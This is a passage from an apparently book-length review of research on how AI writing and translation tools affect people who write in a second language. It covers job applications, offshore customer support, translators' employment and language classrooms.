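The model's assumption that the AI boost is unrelated to the noise matters a lot for L2 applicants, because poor English is part of the noise when someone writes in a second language. Suppose poor English accounts for half the noise variance, and a tool removes that half and does nothing else. The variance of the signal falls from 2 to 1.5, ρ² rises to 2/3, and the error drops from 0.50 to 0.33, even though the tool has not favoured experts. This is the clarity view in the terms of the signalling model. The two views therefore disagree about whether a tool mostly removes the language problem from a letter or adds apparent expertise that the applicant doesn't have. A spelling checker can do only the first, while a chatbot can do both, depending on what the applicant asks for.

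### Experts, non-experts and ChatGPT

Cowgill and colleagues tested the model in 2023 with people recruited on Prolific, a website for research participants. The 343 writers were jobseekers with experience in either data science or management consulting, or entrepreneurs with experience in either retail or education. Each wrote two pitches unaided, one for the field they knew and one for the field they didn't, and could then use ChatGPT to improve them. The 801 evaluators had experience of hiring or investing in the relevant field. They each read eight pitches, knew which ones had involved ChatGPT, and estimated how likely it was that the writer had worked in the field. This produced 6,440 evaluations.

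Pitches written with ChatGPT were rated 4 to 6% higher and were more alike. On average, evaluators gave the writer a 45% chance of being an expert whether or not ChatGPT had helped, much as the model predicts when everyone knows about the tool. But they became worse at distinguishing experts from non-experts, and screening errors rose by 4 to 9%, depending on the measure.

Those percentages come from measures on a logarithmic scale. The plain average of the squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could be due to chance. The evaluators were already poor and overconfident judges of expertise before ChatGPT made the task harder. Answering "50%" every time would have given an error of 0.25, which is better than they managed. When they put the chance that a writer was an expert above 80%, they were right 54% of the time.

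The results differ by language background. ChatGPT raised the squared error by roughly 19% for writers in English-speaking countries and lowered it by roughly 16% for writers in other countries, such as France, Mexico, Poland and South Korea. It helped non-experts more than experts in the English-speaking countries (estimated covariance of −0.034) and experts more than non-experts in the other countries (+0.056).

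Cowgill and colleagues had expected something like this. Getting a good pitch out of ChatGPT requires asking follow-up questions and noticing invented details, which is difficult in a language you don't know well. A Polish entrepreneur who has spent years in education technology will at least know the English terms used in her field. She can steer the chatbot and spot its mistakes, while a Polish entrepreneur from another industry struggles with both the subject and the English. The experts' pitches changed more after they got ChatGPT, which fits this account.

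This result is encouraging, but it has two limitations. The improvement is clear on only one of the two measures of accuracy. On the other, the evaluators' own uncertainty, the difference between the two groups of countries was not statistically significant. The groups are also divided by country rather than by first language, although the two match fairly well where first languages are known, with a correlation of about 0.8.

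Better screening also doesn't necessarily narrow the gap, because it helps L2 applicants who know their field and hurts those who don't. ChatGPT slightly widened the gap in the quality of the text produced. Ratings rose by about 2% for writers from non-English-speaking countries as a group, compared with 7% for the others. This may have changed, since newer chatbots need less guidance than the 2023 version and people can instruct them in their own language.

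### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Both experiments grouped applicants by country, as a rough stand-in for language. Two large studies of the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com instead grouped applicants by writing skill or ability. Weak writers and L2 writers overlap, but weak writers also include native speakers who send the same careless letter to every employer, so the results apply only partly to L2 writers.

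On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter for any job. Employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5.5 million applications for 106,714 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the launch to five months after. They scored how well each letter was tailored to the job by how many of the letter's distinctive words also appeared in the advert. Before the launch, tailored letters did noticeably better.

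Using the button raised the chance that an employer would get in touch by 3.56 percentage points, from a base of about 7%. The effect is large but imprecisely estimated, and significant only at the 10% level. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month earlier, which makes it harder to isolate the button's effect. Although the letters stayed just as well tailored, the benefit of having access faded after two months, perhaps because employers had learned to recognise them.

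Across the whole market, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 51%, and the link with a job offer fell by 79%. Employers relied slightly more on the platform's review score, which summarises a worker's past jobs there. The total number of hires did not noticeably change, so Cui and colleagues found no sign that better letters had created more jobs.

Weaker writers' letters improved most with the AI tool, which narrowed the gap in letter quality. But stronger writers spent longer editing the tool's drafts. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, about half the average rate for AI-assisted applications. The editing may not have caused the difference, since workers may edit more carefully when a job suits them. If editing does improve the chance of an offer, L2 applicants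 will find it harder to benefit, because improving an English draft requires good English.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data on coding jobs from the same platform to study who loses when cover letters stop working as a signal. Before LLMs, tailoring a letter better by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailored letters, because tailoring predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After LLMs spread, tailoring no longer predicted this.

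Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if writing took no effort and employers therefore learned nothing from letters. In the simulation, workers could compete only on price and on what their profiles showed.

| Outcome in the simulation | Change from the market before LLMs |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
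| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Jobs that end in a hire | −1.5% |
| Workers' overall gains from the market | −4% |
| Employers' overall gains | up by less than 1% |

The most able workers lose because they tend to charge more and, without letters, can't show why they are worth it. Employers get weaker workers but pay less for them, so they end up about as well off as before. This is the extreme case, in which letters are worthless. According to Cui and colleagues' figures, letters had lost much, but not all, of their value by September 2023.

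The simulation's results are hard to interpret for L2 workers because Galdin and Silbert did not measure ability directly. They infer it from the price a worker asks and the effort she puts into her applications, assuming that able workers find a good application easier to write. A good programmer who struggles to write in English may put in less effort, and the model would then underestimate her ability. Some of the "least able" workers who gain may be people like her. If so, part of the apparent loss of merit is the removal of a language penalty. The data don't show how large that part is.

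### Better letters, same interview chances

Freelance coding is an unusual job market, and a cover letter may matter more when a company hires a graduate for a permanent post. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues ran a cover-letter competition in spring 2024 for 137 students at two Dutch universities. Students had an hour to apply for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group access to ChatGPT and ten minutes' training in it, and blocked it for the rest. Two recruiters from the company graded each application without knowing about the experiment.

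ChatGPT improved students' application letters by 0.22 standard deviations, a result significant only at the 10% level, and the weakest letters improved most. But recruiters were no more inclined to invite the students to an interview. Recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the letter, while ChatGPT mainly improved the opening and closing paragraphs. When students asked for help with their motivation, it often gave them text, but recruiters did not rate those passages significantly higher. ChatGPT also cut spelling and grammar errors by more than a third, but it used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

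The experiment had too few students to detect an increase in interviews as small as the 8% rise in hires on the freelance marketplace. The students used GPT-3.5, the free version at the time, and a current model might write a more convincing paragraph about why someone wants to work for a bank.

These students are a poor guide to applicants who struggle with English. All had taken a degree taught in English, and those without ChatGPT made 2.8 errors per 100 words, compared with about 8 in the résumé trial. Abbas Nejad and colleagues also compare stronger and weaker letters rather than native and non-native speakers. Applicants whose English is bad enough to hide their motivation might gain much more from ChatGPT than these students did.

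In a second experiment, 401 recruiters read some of the same letters. Telling them which letters involved AI did not change their ratings on average, but they rated the best letters more highly when they knew that a person had written them unaided. When they were not told, recruiters did no better than chance at identifying which letters involved AI. L2 applicants who disclose AI help with a very good letter may therefore face the same risk as L2 authors who disclose it.

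### What employers use instead of letters

Employers who trust application letters less want other evidence. In the experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators said they would pay 6 to 9% more for a background check or market research when a pitch had involved ChatGPT. When asked what else they would use to choose between job candidates, they most often named interviews. In an interview for Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says employers on Freelancer.com receive about 60 applications within minutes. She expects more live conversations and tests for valuable jobs, and more short trial contracts.

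These substitutes would affect L2 applicants very differently. An interview in English tests the language skills that a writing tool had compensated for, and does so under time pressure. In the calculation of Tuan's average disadvantage, it lowers *p*, the share of important occasions on which he can use the tool. Such an interview is fair if the job involves talking to English-speaking clients all day. It makes less sense for a database job, where the employer may learn as little about his competence from a halting interview as from his spelling.

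Work history doesn't depend on English the way a cover letter does, but it favours people who already have one. Peer reviewers may similarly fall back on an author's institution when they stop trusting the prose. Work history may also be a poor guide to ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything visible on a worker's profile, including reputation, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability. If so, an employer who switches from letters to review scores would exclude newcomers and still learn little about applicants' ability.

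A short paid trial looks like the best option for applicants working in a second language, where the work allows it. Galdin gives the example of hiring someone for the first 10% of a job and then deciding whether to continue. The employer sees actual code or bookkeeping, and Tuan can do the work with the same tools he would use once hired.

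## Customer support and the demand for language skills

Once Tuan has the job, his employer may give him the writing tool. Companies adopted these tools early in customer support, where much of the work goes to people in the Philippines and India who write to American customers in English. Employers pay these workers partly for their good English, and translators' work depends entirely on their language skills. Software that writes fluent text can help both groups do their jobs better, but it can also make them easier to replace.

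### AI suggestions for support agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The customers were small businesses in the United States, and a typical chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong. About 89% of the agents worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines.

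The tool used a GPT model from before ChatGPT. The tool's developer had trained the model further on the company's past chats, labeled by outcome and by whether a top agent had handled them. The tool followed each conversation and offered the agent possible replies and links to technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they adopted 38% of them.

Most of the rollout took place between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Agents needed a training session before using the tool, and only two people gave the sessions, so agents on the same team got it at different times. In the average team, 5% of agents had the tool in October 2020 and about 70% in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore use a difference-in-differences design, with agents who did not have the tool as the comparison group.

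Managers decided which agents got the tool first, which would bias the result if they favoured people who were about to improve anyway. The estimated effect was larger when the researchers used the date an agent's whole team began using the tool instead of the agent's own date. The company had also run a pilot with some 50 agents, randomly choosing about half to get the tool. The results were similar, but the researchers could not identify the pilot's control group, so they compared the 22 chosen agents with other colleagues.

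With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour, and customers were as satisfied as before. The weakest fifth of agents, ranked by speed, success and customer ratings, improved by 36%. The strongest fifth did not get faster overall, and the quality of their work slipped slightly, perhaps because they accepted adequate suggestions instead of writing something better. After two months on the job with the tool, new agents did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not have it.

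Customers also became more polite, and they asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often. If customers take unfamiliar English as a sign of incompetence, as some reviewers of scientific papers do, an agent in Manila has more to gain from this than one in Ohio. But the result combines all agents, so it doesn't show whether the tool reduced that prejudice.

The weak agents who gained did not necessarily have weak English. An agent can write well and still be slow because they don't understand payroll software. A randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), suggests the same. The lowest-rated fifth of agents again gained most in customer ratings, although most of them presumably worked in their own language.

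### Better English on the screen

To measure English proficiency, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had Gemini, Google's LLM, score the agents' chats from 1 to 5 on how easy the text was to understand and on how likely it was that a native speaker of American English had written it. Both scores rose in both countries after agents got the tool, but they rose more in the Philippines than in the United States, so the gap in the text agents produced narrowed.

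The language gap was already small before the tool arrived, when the middle half of agents scored between 4.28 and 4.67 for being easy to understand. English is an official language of the Philippines, many graduates there speak it almost like natives, and a company would be unlikely to hire someone for this work who couldn't write it well. The study therefore can't show how the tool would affect people with much weaker English.

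The second scale also measures how American someone sounds, which is different from how well they write. Filipino agents often wish customers "a blessed day", which is correct English but unusual in American customer service, so it lowers their scores. Filimonovic and colleagues found the same pull towards American norms in scientific abstracts. It probably matters less in customer support, since an agent who writes only to Americans has a practical reason to sound familiar to them.

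Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the higher scores as an improvement in workers' English skills, but the scores measure assisted performance, because they cover everything an agent sent, including suggestions copied from the tool. An agent who pastes in a third of her replies will score higher even if the English she writes herself hasn't changed.

### When the tool stopped working

The tool's servers occasionally failed for anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours, and agents had to work without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to test whether agents had learned anything, comparing chats during outages with chats from before the agents had the tool. If agents had only been copying, they should have fallen back to their old speed or below it.

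During outages, chats were still about 15 to 25% shorter than before the tool arrived, compared with 10 to 15% shorter when it was working. Agents are unlikely to have worked faster without help than with it. Outages were rare and did not happen at random, so these chats may have been easier, and the estimates are imprecise.

Agents who lost the tool in an outage a month after getting it were barely faster than before they had it, while those who lost it after three months were clearly faster. The gain appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Those who had mostly ignored them were no faster during outages, even after months of access. We would expect this if agents learned from suggestions they tried on customers, although the keenest users may also have been the quickest learners.

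Agents evidently retained some skill during outages, but it may not have been better English. The outage analysis measures only how long chats took, and an agent who has learned to ask early which version of the software a customer owns will finish sooner even if her English has not improved. Applying the same fluency scores to chats written during outages would test language learning much better, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not report such a test.

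The agents plausibly learned some language, because they read suggestions they could understand, in a situation they cared about, and wrote most of their messages themselves. But they often saw a good sentence before trying to write one, which is the problem Jana had with the translator.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Argentina that tested more directly what people keep, though it compared levels of education, not language backgrounds. The 1,174 participants, aged 25 to 45, received an email from a fictitious boss about a business problem. Working in Spanish, they had to study a short report, then write a reply that explained the problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The less educated participants had finished school but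 completed less than half of any further course or degree.

The table gives average scores in standard deviations, with the less educated group without AI set to zero.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| With AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |

AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated participants. Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked everyone to explain the cause of the problem and recall details from the report. Less educated participants who had used AI did slightly better than those who had not (by 0.17 standard deviations), but still scored 0.20 standard deviations below more educated AI users. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies whether or not they made an effort themselves, but those who had made an effort did much better on the later questions.

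The later questions came straight after the task and concerned the same case, so they tested whether people understood the reply they had sent, not whether they would handle the next problem better. Still, neither these adults nor the support agents show the loss of unassisted skill that researchers have found among some pupils who do homework with AI. One likely reason is that both groups had to produce a useful result, and understanding the problem helped them do it.

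### Pay and jobs in offshore support

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay, but managers told them that bonuses make up an estimated 20 to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay and had probably risen with the tool. The managers also said that companies commonly raise targets when too many agents reach them. An agent could then end up doing 15% more work for the same pay.

She could also lose her job. The researchers calculate that the company could handle the same number of problems in 12% fewer hours. Everyone could keep the same hours only if customers brought about 14% more problems, which might happen if better service encouraged more people to ask for help. If a chatbot also handled 30% of customers alone, and the agents serving the rest had the tool, the company would need only 0.7 × 0.88, or about 62%, of the original hours.

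OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that customer support would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). The Philippines would be among the first places affected. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Most of these jobs are in contact centres and related services, whose industry association counted 1.68 million full-time employees, up 4% (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*).

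Job growth in the Philippine outsourcing industry has slowed, however, while export revenue keeps rising (Ammachchi, 2026, *The Philippine Paradox*). *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026) reports that the industry's plan through 2028 now puts less weight on hiring and more on AI skills and higher-value work. Some of these figures come from the industry, which wants to reassure its clients and workers. The figures also can't show how many people it would have hired without AI.

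The main worry is that the tool may reduce how many beginners companies hire, even though beginners were found to gain most from it. A new agent who becomes competent in two months is better value for an employer, but the routine questions on which beginners used to learn are also the easiest to leave to a chatbot.

### Translators

For support agents, language is one skill among several. Translators sell little else, and software has competed with them for much longer.

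The quality of Google Translate rose sharply when Google moved it to neural networks in 2016 and 2017. Because human translators had no influence over the timing, *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* treats the change as a natural experiment on a large online labour market. The better software reduced the number of human translation jobs, both across the market and for individual translators.

Oxford researchers Llanos-Paredes and Frey looked for the same effect in ordinary employment. They compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, the year Google Translate became a phone app. They used local interest in Google Translate to estimate machine translation use, and found that translator employment grew less where use was higher.

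Such a comparison could mislead. A city with many new immigrants may have more searches for Google Translate and also more jobs for interpreters, which would hide some of the harm to translators' jobs. In another city, employers who are cutting costs may hire fewer translators and turn to free software, which would exaggerate the harm. Llanos-Paredes and Frey addressed this with an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much people use the app but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, and both methods supported the finding.

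In an essay about the study, Frey estimates that machine translation led to the loss of about 28,000 translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a machine-made summary of a lecture on the research, reports that each 1% rise in use reduced growth in translator employment by 0.7 percentage points. Most of the 28,000 jobs were never created, rather than cut. Demand can grow more slowly without falling, which may be why OECD research summarised by Marques (2023), in *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals*, found no general fall in demand for language professionals in job adverts from 2015 to 2019.

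Since then the profession has begun to shrink. Translators' share of American employment is down almost 20% from its peak, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, and their typical wage is now consistently below the average for the whole economy. These figures leave out freelancers, who probably fared worse. New translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. A review of the research, *AI and jobs* (2025), also concludes that translators on such platforms earned less after ChatGPT. Prices there barely changed, so translators lost income mainly because they had less work.

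Translation agencies have cut rates as well. Many now translate by machine and pay people to correct the result, a job the industry calls post-editing. A translator of television subtitles from English into Czech told the Financial Times that one big agency used to pay $5 per minute of video and now pays $1.50. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same. Another translator called checking a machine's text against the original "two or three times harder" than translating it. Many experienced translators refuse the work, and less skilled ones take their place.

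The change has gone about as far in China. Close to 30% of translation jobs there involve no human, and about another 40% are post-editing, according to industry figures in 樊's *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (2026). The industry's output fell in 2025, though the statistics exclude technology companies that sell AI translation. Four translators describe the effects in 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026). Good written translation once paid 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters, but 150 to 200 is now common. The pandemic and the departure of foreign companies account for part of the drop.

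The same article shows how differently translators are faring. One runs a medical translation company and earns a steady income because her clients need confidentiality and someone who can handle a live meeting. Beginners can hardly enter the field, because clients want translators with years of experience, and the cheap jobs where beginners used to gain it now go to software or pay next to nothing.

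Interpreters work with speech, which software took longer to handle well. Many still have jobs, but those at the American company LanguageLine report heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout as the company brings in AI (Thompson, 2026, *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*).

### Who gains and who loses

AI writing tools let more people compete for work in English. Tuan can keep the books for a client in Chicago if software improves the English in his emails, and the client gets a wider choice of bookkeepers. Frey hopes that small firms in places such as Nairobi and Dhaka will be able to bid for projects abroad, though this is a prediction, not a finding of his study. It is more convincing for Dhaka than for Nairobi, because English is an official language in Kenya and many professionals there already work in it.

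Tuan's gain is partly a loss for people who had less competition because their English was good, such as Filipino support agents. The Philippines won this work partly through its English, and a company that can use software to produce fluent text has less reason to choose Manila over a cheaper city where fewer people speak the language. The employment figures show no such move yet. If it happens, some L2 workers will gain and others will lose, while the gap between native and non-native speakers may hardly change.

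Machine translation also lowers the return on learning a language. Llanos-Paredes and Frey analysed millions of American job adverts and found that demand for Spanish, Chinese, German, French and Japanese grew more slowly where people used machine translation more. The slowdown was milder in IT and engineering. This hurts graduates who studied these languages, but also many immigrants. A nurse from Mexico may write English less easily than her colleagues but know Spanish better. Translation software helps her write English but makes her Spanish less valuable.

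The lower return could lead fewer people to learn a language. Suppose good English adds $2 an hour to someone's pay, or $4,000 over a working year of 2,000 hours, and a course costs $5,000 in fees and lost earnings. The course pays for itself in 15 months. If software cuts the premium to 50 cents an hour, recovering the cost takes five years, and many people will sensibly decide against the course. They would then depend on the software permanently, even though no one had lost any language skills.

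The premium for language skills is unlikely to fall equally everywhere. Adults who won places in the Massachusetts English classes earned much more afterwards, and some of that must have come from being able to talk to customers, supervisors and colleagues. A tool for writing emails doesn't replace that ability. Fluent speech may become more valuable where employers use interviews to check what they can no longer judge from a written application.

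A support agent replaced by a chatbot doesn't benefit from AI writing suggestions, and the English she worked to learn may be worth less in her next job if other employers use the same software. The company saves her wages, and customers get answers sooner. Customers who speak little English may gain the most, because a chatbot can answer them in their own language when no bilingual agent is on duty.

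## Translation tools and chatbots in language classrooms

Pupils write essays to get better at writing, so what matters is how well they write without help. This differs from customer support, where a customer with a payroll problem needs the answer and doesn't care who worded it. Yet many classroom studies measure only how well pupils write with help.

Studies in this area compare learners with each other or with their own earlier work, not with native speakers. They are still relevant to the gap in unassisted skill between learners and native speakers, because writing essays with assistance narrows that gap only if learners retain something they learned from it.

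### The same essay four times

One of the few studies to measure how much pupils keep comes from a South Korean middle school. Lee and Kang (2024), in *Effects of machine translation on L2 writing proficiency*, had 59 pupils aged 14 write about a person they respected. The pupils had studied English for five years but were still beginners. In earlier years they had taken fill-in-the-blank tests, because most of them could not write a paragraph. This time they wrote the essay in English four times:

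1. They had 20 minutes and no help, and could switch to Korean when they got stuck. About 45% wrote mostly in Korean.
2. They wrote the essay in Korean, put it through Google Translate, compared the translation with their first attempt and revised the attempt. The teacher then corrected the remaining errors and gave them a week to study the result.
3. After that week, they wrote the essay again without the translator.
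4. Two weeks later, 31 of them wrote it once more without the translator. The other 28 did so after four weeks. All of them had the Korean text of their essay in front of them, so that they only had to remember the English.

Two raters scored each version from 0 to 5, looking at the language and not at the ideas. The share of the gain that lasted is

(last unaided result − first unaided result) / (assisted result − first unaided result)

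For the score, this is (2.51 − 1.61) / (4.83 − 1.61), or 0.90 / 3.22, which is 28%.

| | Unaided at the start | With Google Translate | Unaided a week later | Unaided at the end | Share of gain that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 5 | 1.61 | 4.83 | 3.66 | 2.51 | 28% |
| Length in words | 43 | 124 | 103 | 73 | 37% |
| Errors, adjusted for length | 8.41 | 1.95 | 3.73 | 5.45 | 46% |
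| Different words used | 18 | 73 | 60 | 47 | 52% |

Lee and Kang conclude that the pupils remembered about half of what they had learned from the translator. That is about right for the range of words they used, but too high for the overall quality of the essay. The final quality score was about half of the assisted score, but the pupils' first attempts had already earned a third of the assisted score. That third reflects English they already knew, so it shouldn't be counted as learned from the translator.

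The pupils had lost a little over a third of their gain in score after the first week, and they lost about as much again by the end. Pupils who waited four weeks averaged 2.25, compared with 2.81 for those who waited two. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no evidence in the figures that the pupils had stopped forgetting.

### Why grammar faded faster than vocabulary

Across the whole class, pupils kept about two-thirds of the reduction in both grammar and vocabulary errors. The grammar and vocabulary results differ only when pupils who waited two weeks are counted separately from those who waited four.

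| Errors, adjusted for length | Unaided at the start | With Google Translate | Unaided, two-week group | Unaided, four-week group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 4.22 | 1.04 | 1.47 | 3.00 |
| Vocabulary | 1.77 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

By the same calculation, the two-week group had kept 86% of the improvement in grammar and the four-week group only 38%. For vocabulary, the figures are 69% and 64%. (The starting and assisted figures are averages for the whole class, and the two groups contain different pupils, so part of the drop in grammar may come from who happened to be in which group.)

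One girl, for example, began her first attempt with "My repect person is YJS", referring to a Korean entertainer. With the translator she wrote "The person I respect the most is YJS", and she reproduced that sentence correctly a week later. In the final version she wrote "My person respect most is YJS", keeping the correct spelling of "respect" but losing the sentence structure.

A translation tool makes words easy to learn because pupils look up each one when they need it. One girl didn't know the English for "sense of humour", typed it in Korean, and remembered the English phrase until the end of the study. Grammar is harder for beginners to learn this way, because a pattern runs across several words and the tool doesn't point it out or explain it. They have to notice the pattern and work out the rule from an example. Lee and Kang think their pupils memorised sentences containing new grammar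 without understanding them, which would explain why they could repeat them after a week but not after a month. They recommend that teachers go through the new grammar with the class afterwards.

### What else could explain the lasting gain

The study had no control group, so even the 28% may not be due to the translator. Anyone who writes the same essay four times is likely to get better at it. The pupils also spent a week studying a text their teacher had corrected, and they might have learned as much from an English version written by the teacher. They had 20 minutes each time, but at the start they also had to think of something to say, while at the end they had their Korean text to work from.

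Lee and Kang argue that pupils with two 45-minute English lessons a week were unlikely to improve this much in so short a time without the translator. That is a fair reason to doubt that general progress in English explains the improvement, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the pupils improved because they had practised this one essay.

Lee and Kang describe an earlier study, from 2019, in which Fredholm followed secondary-school pupils learning Spanish. Those with Google Translate used more varied vocabulary, but the advantage disappeared as soon as they wrote without it. Lee and Kang suggest that the Korean pupils' results may have differed because Fredholm's pupils wrote about different topics before and after. If so, the Korean pupils had mostly learned to write one particular essay, and would have benefited much less on an unfamiliar topic, which is what exams usually set.

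The translator had one advantage that the scores don't measure, which is that it let more pupils write an essay. Without it, nearly half of them could not have attempted the essay in English at all, and would realistically have done another fill-in-the-blank exercise instead. A pupil who keeps a quarter of the improvement from a real essay may still be better off than one who never writes one.

Results are less discouraging when students use machine translation regularly over a longer period. Dae-Min Kang followed 130 Korean university students for *The effects of machine translation (MT) use on the writing quality* (2026). They wrote essays without machine translation in the first and last classes of a general English course, and used it for four essays in between. At all three proficiency levels, the last essay was more accurate and more fluent than the first. Because every student both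 used the translator and took the course, it's unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. The results do suggest that writing four essays with machine translation in a term did no obvious damage.

### ChatGPT compared with self-editing

A chatbot can explain a correction, which Google Translate does not do, so it ought to be better at teaching grammar. Thomas and Huntley (2026), in *A Cynical Pilot Study on AI-Assisted University Student Writing Development*, tested this with 93 first-year students in two sections of an English course in Japan. The students wrote five short essays over one semester. They drafted each one in class in 15 minutes, under supervision and without tools, and then revised it with a checklist covering spelling, word choice and the links between ideas. One section revised alone. The other asked ChatGPT for feedback on the checklist points.

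Thomas and Huntley scored only the first drafts, so their results show what the students could do unaided. The score runs from 0 to 4 and adds up length, variety of words, relevance to the topic and accuracy. Between the first and fourth essays it rose by 0.21 in the section that edited alone and by 0.18 in the ChatGPT section, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (They left out the fifth essay because its topic turned out to be harder.)

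Accuracy is the exception. Thomas and Huntley counted five types of error, which fell from 11.6 to 10.0 per 100 words in the ChatGPT section but rose from 10.5 to 14.3 in the section that edited alone. The ChatGPT students may have learned some grammar from its corrections. But they also wrote their drafts straight after 45 minutes of silent reading in English, while the other section wrote first and read afterwards. Thomas and Huntley plan to swap the timetable to find out which explanation is right. The students who edited alone improved more at staying on topic, perhaps because they paid more attention to their teacher's comments.

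The study is too small to settle much. Its figures are consistent both with ChatGPT having cut the semester's gain by about 70% and with ChatGPT having raised it by a third. The students revised at home, so some of those who were supposed to edit alone may have used a chatbot too. The score is also crude, because longer texts repeat more words and so lose marks for variety. Nobody taught the ChatGPT section how to learn from the feedback, though most students probably use ChatGPT without such teaching.

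One side effect was that students in the ChatGPT section began to hand in more plagiarised work, both in other assignments and in the supposedly unaided drafts. Thomas and Huntley removed those drafts from the data. The class had used ChatGPT only for feedback, but students had evidently discovered that it could also do the writing.

How learners treat AI suggestions may matter more than how often they ask for them. In *Does using LLMs in daily life help or hinder learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues followed international students who had just arrived in the United States. Each month for six months, the students took a vocabulary test, wrote an essay and reported how they had used AI. How often they used it made no difference to their scores. Those who said they compared suggestions with their own wording and thought about the reasons did better than those who skimmed and accepted them. But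 only 15 students remained in the final survey, and people who study corrections carefully probably learn more with or without AI.

In the experiment, Li and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group access to a more advanced chatbot and reminded them to use it, but the two groups ended up using AI about equally often. This problem will affect any future study too, because it is now difficult to find a control group that doesn't use these tools.

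### Marks for assisted writing

Compared with these results, the meta-analyses look surprisingly positive. Li, Wang and Yang, in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Promote Second Language Acquisition?*, pooled 41 studies with 3,515 participants and found an average benefit of 0.58 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.19. *A Meta-analysis of ChatGPT's Effects on English Writing in Korean Classrooms* pooled 12 studies of writing alone and found an average benefit of 0.69 standard deviations. If these gains showed what students could do without help, chatbots would be among the most effective teaching aids available.

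There are good reasons to doubt that the measured gains reflect learners' own ability. The pooled analysis by Li, Wang and Yang found especially large effects in studies lasting one to seven days. A learner's ability should improve more over a term than over a week, while a chatbot improves a text the first time anyone uses it. Novelty could also produce this pattern, as could vocabulary tests held the day after the lesson. *Can generative AI really improve language learning?*, which summarises 51 studies, likewise warns that most of them were short and many relied on learners' self-reports. The analysis by Li, Wang and Yang also found stronger effects for less commonly taught languages, perhaps because their learners have few other people to practise with.

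Thomas and Huntley examined some of the individual studies more closely and found that they often credited students with the chatbot's work. In one university course with 15 participants, the teachers supplied a prompt that told ChatGPT to write a six-paragraph autobiography from the student's experiences and make it sound natural enough that nobody could tell a chatbot had written it. The course report concluded that the students' writing quality had improved significantly. In another study, of four undergraduates, the software had added ideas and examples that were missing from a student's draft.

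Assisted writing still matters to someone like Tuan, who can use the tool at his desk. But a meta-analysis that averages studies of assisted and unaided writing can't show how much people have learned. Longer-term evidence from tests and exams comes mostly from other studies, of homework in a Chinese county and guided tutoring in Nigeria.

### Beginners and advanced learners

Weaker writers can gain the most while using the tool. The Korean beginners wrote only a few broken sentences without it but got nearly full marks with it. Susanto, Woo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Crutch or the Ceiling?*, a study of AI-assisted writing by 90 secondary pupils in Hong Kong. In 2022, 44 pupils wrote stories with early language models, which produced one or a few sentences at a time. The other 46 wrote feature articles with ChatGPT and its competitors, which can produce a whole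 article.

The 30 best essays in each group earned similar marks. Among the rest, essays written with the newer models often scored nearly twice as high as those written with the older ones. The improvement was largest in content, then in organisation, and smallest in language. This suggests that the newer chatbots supplied ideas and structure as well as English, which makes the essays even weaker evidence of what the pupils could do. Essays with a larger share of AI text tended to get lower marks, probably in part because weaker writers relied on it more.

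The comparison is shaky because the two groups contained different pupils who wrote different kinds of text, and a passable article may be easier to produce than a passable story. Susanto and colleagues also ranked the pupils by their assisted essays, so the ranking doesn't show which pupils were weak writers without help. Their warning that high marks may now hide a pupil's true level is still sound.

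Retention seems to follow the opposite pattern. Lo (2025), in *Neural machine translation in EFL classrooms*, had learners of English edit legal texts with machine translation, then tested their vocabulary without it. Learners at both proficiency levels improved their vocabulary with the tool and remembered it immediately afterwards, but only those with better English still remembered it in a later test.

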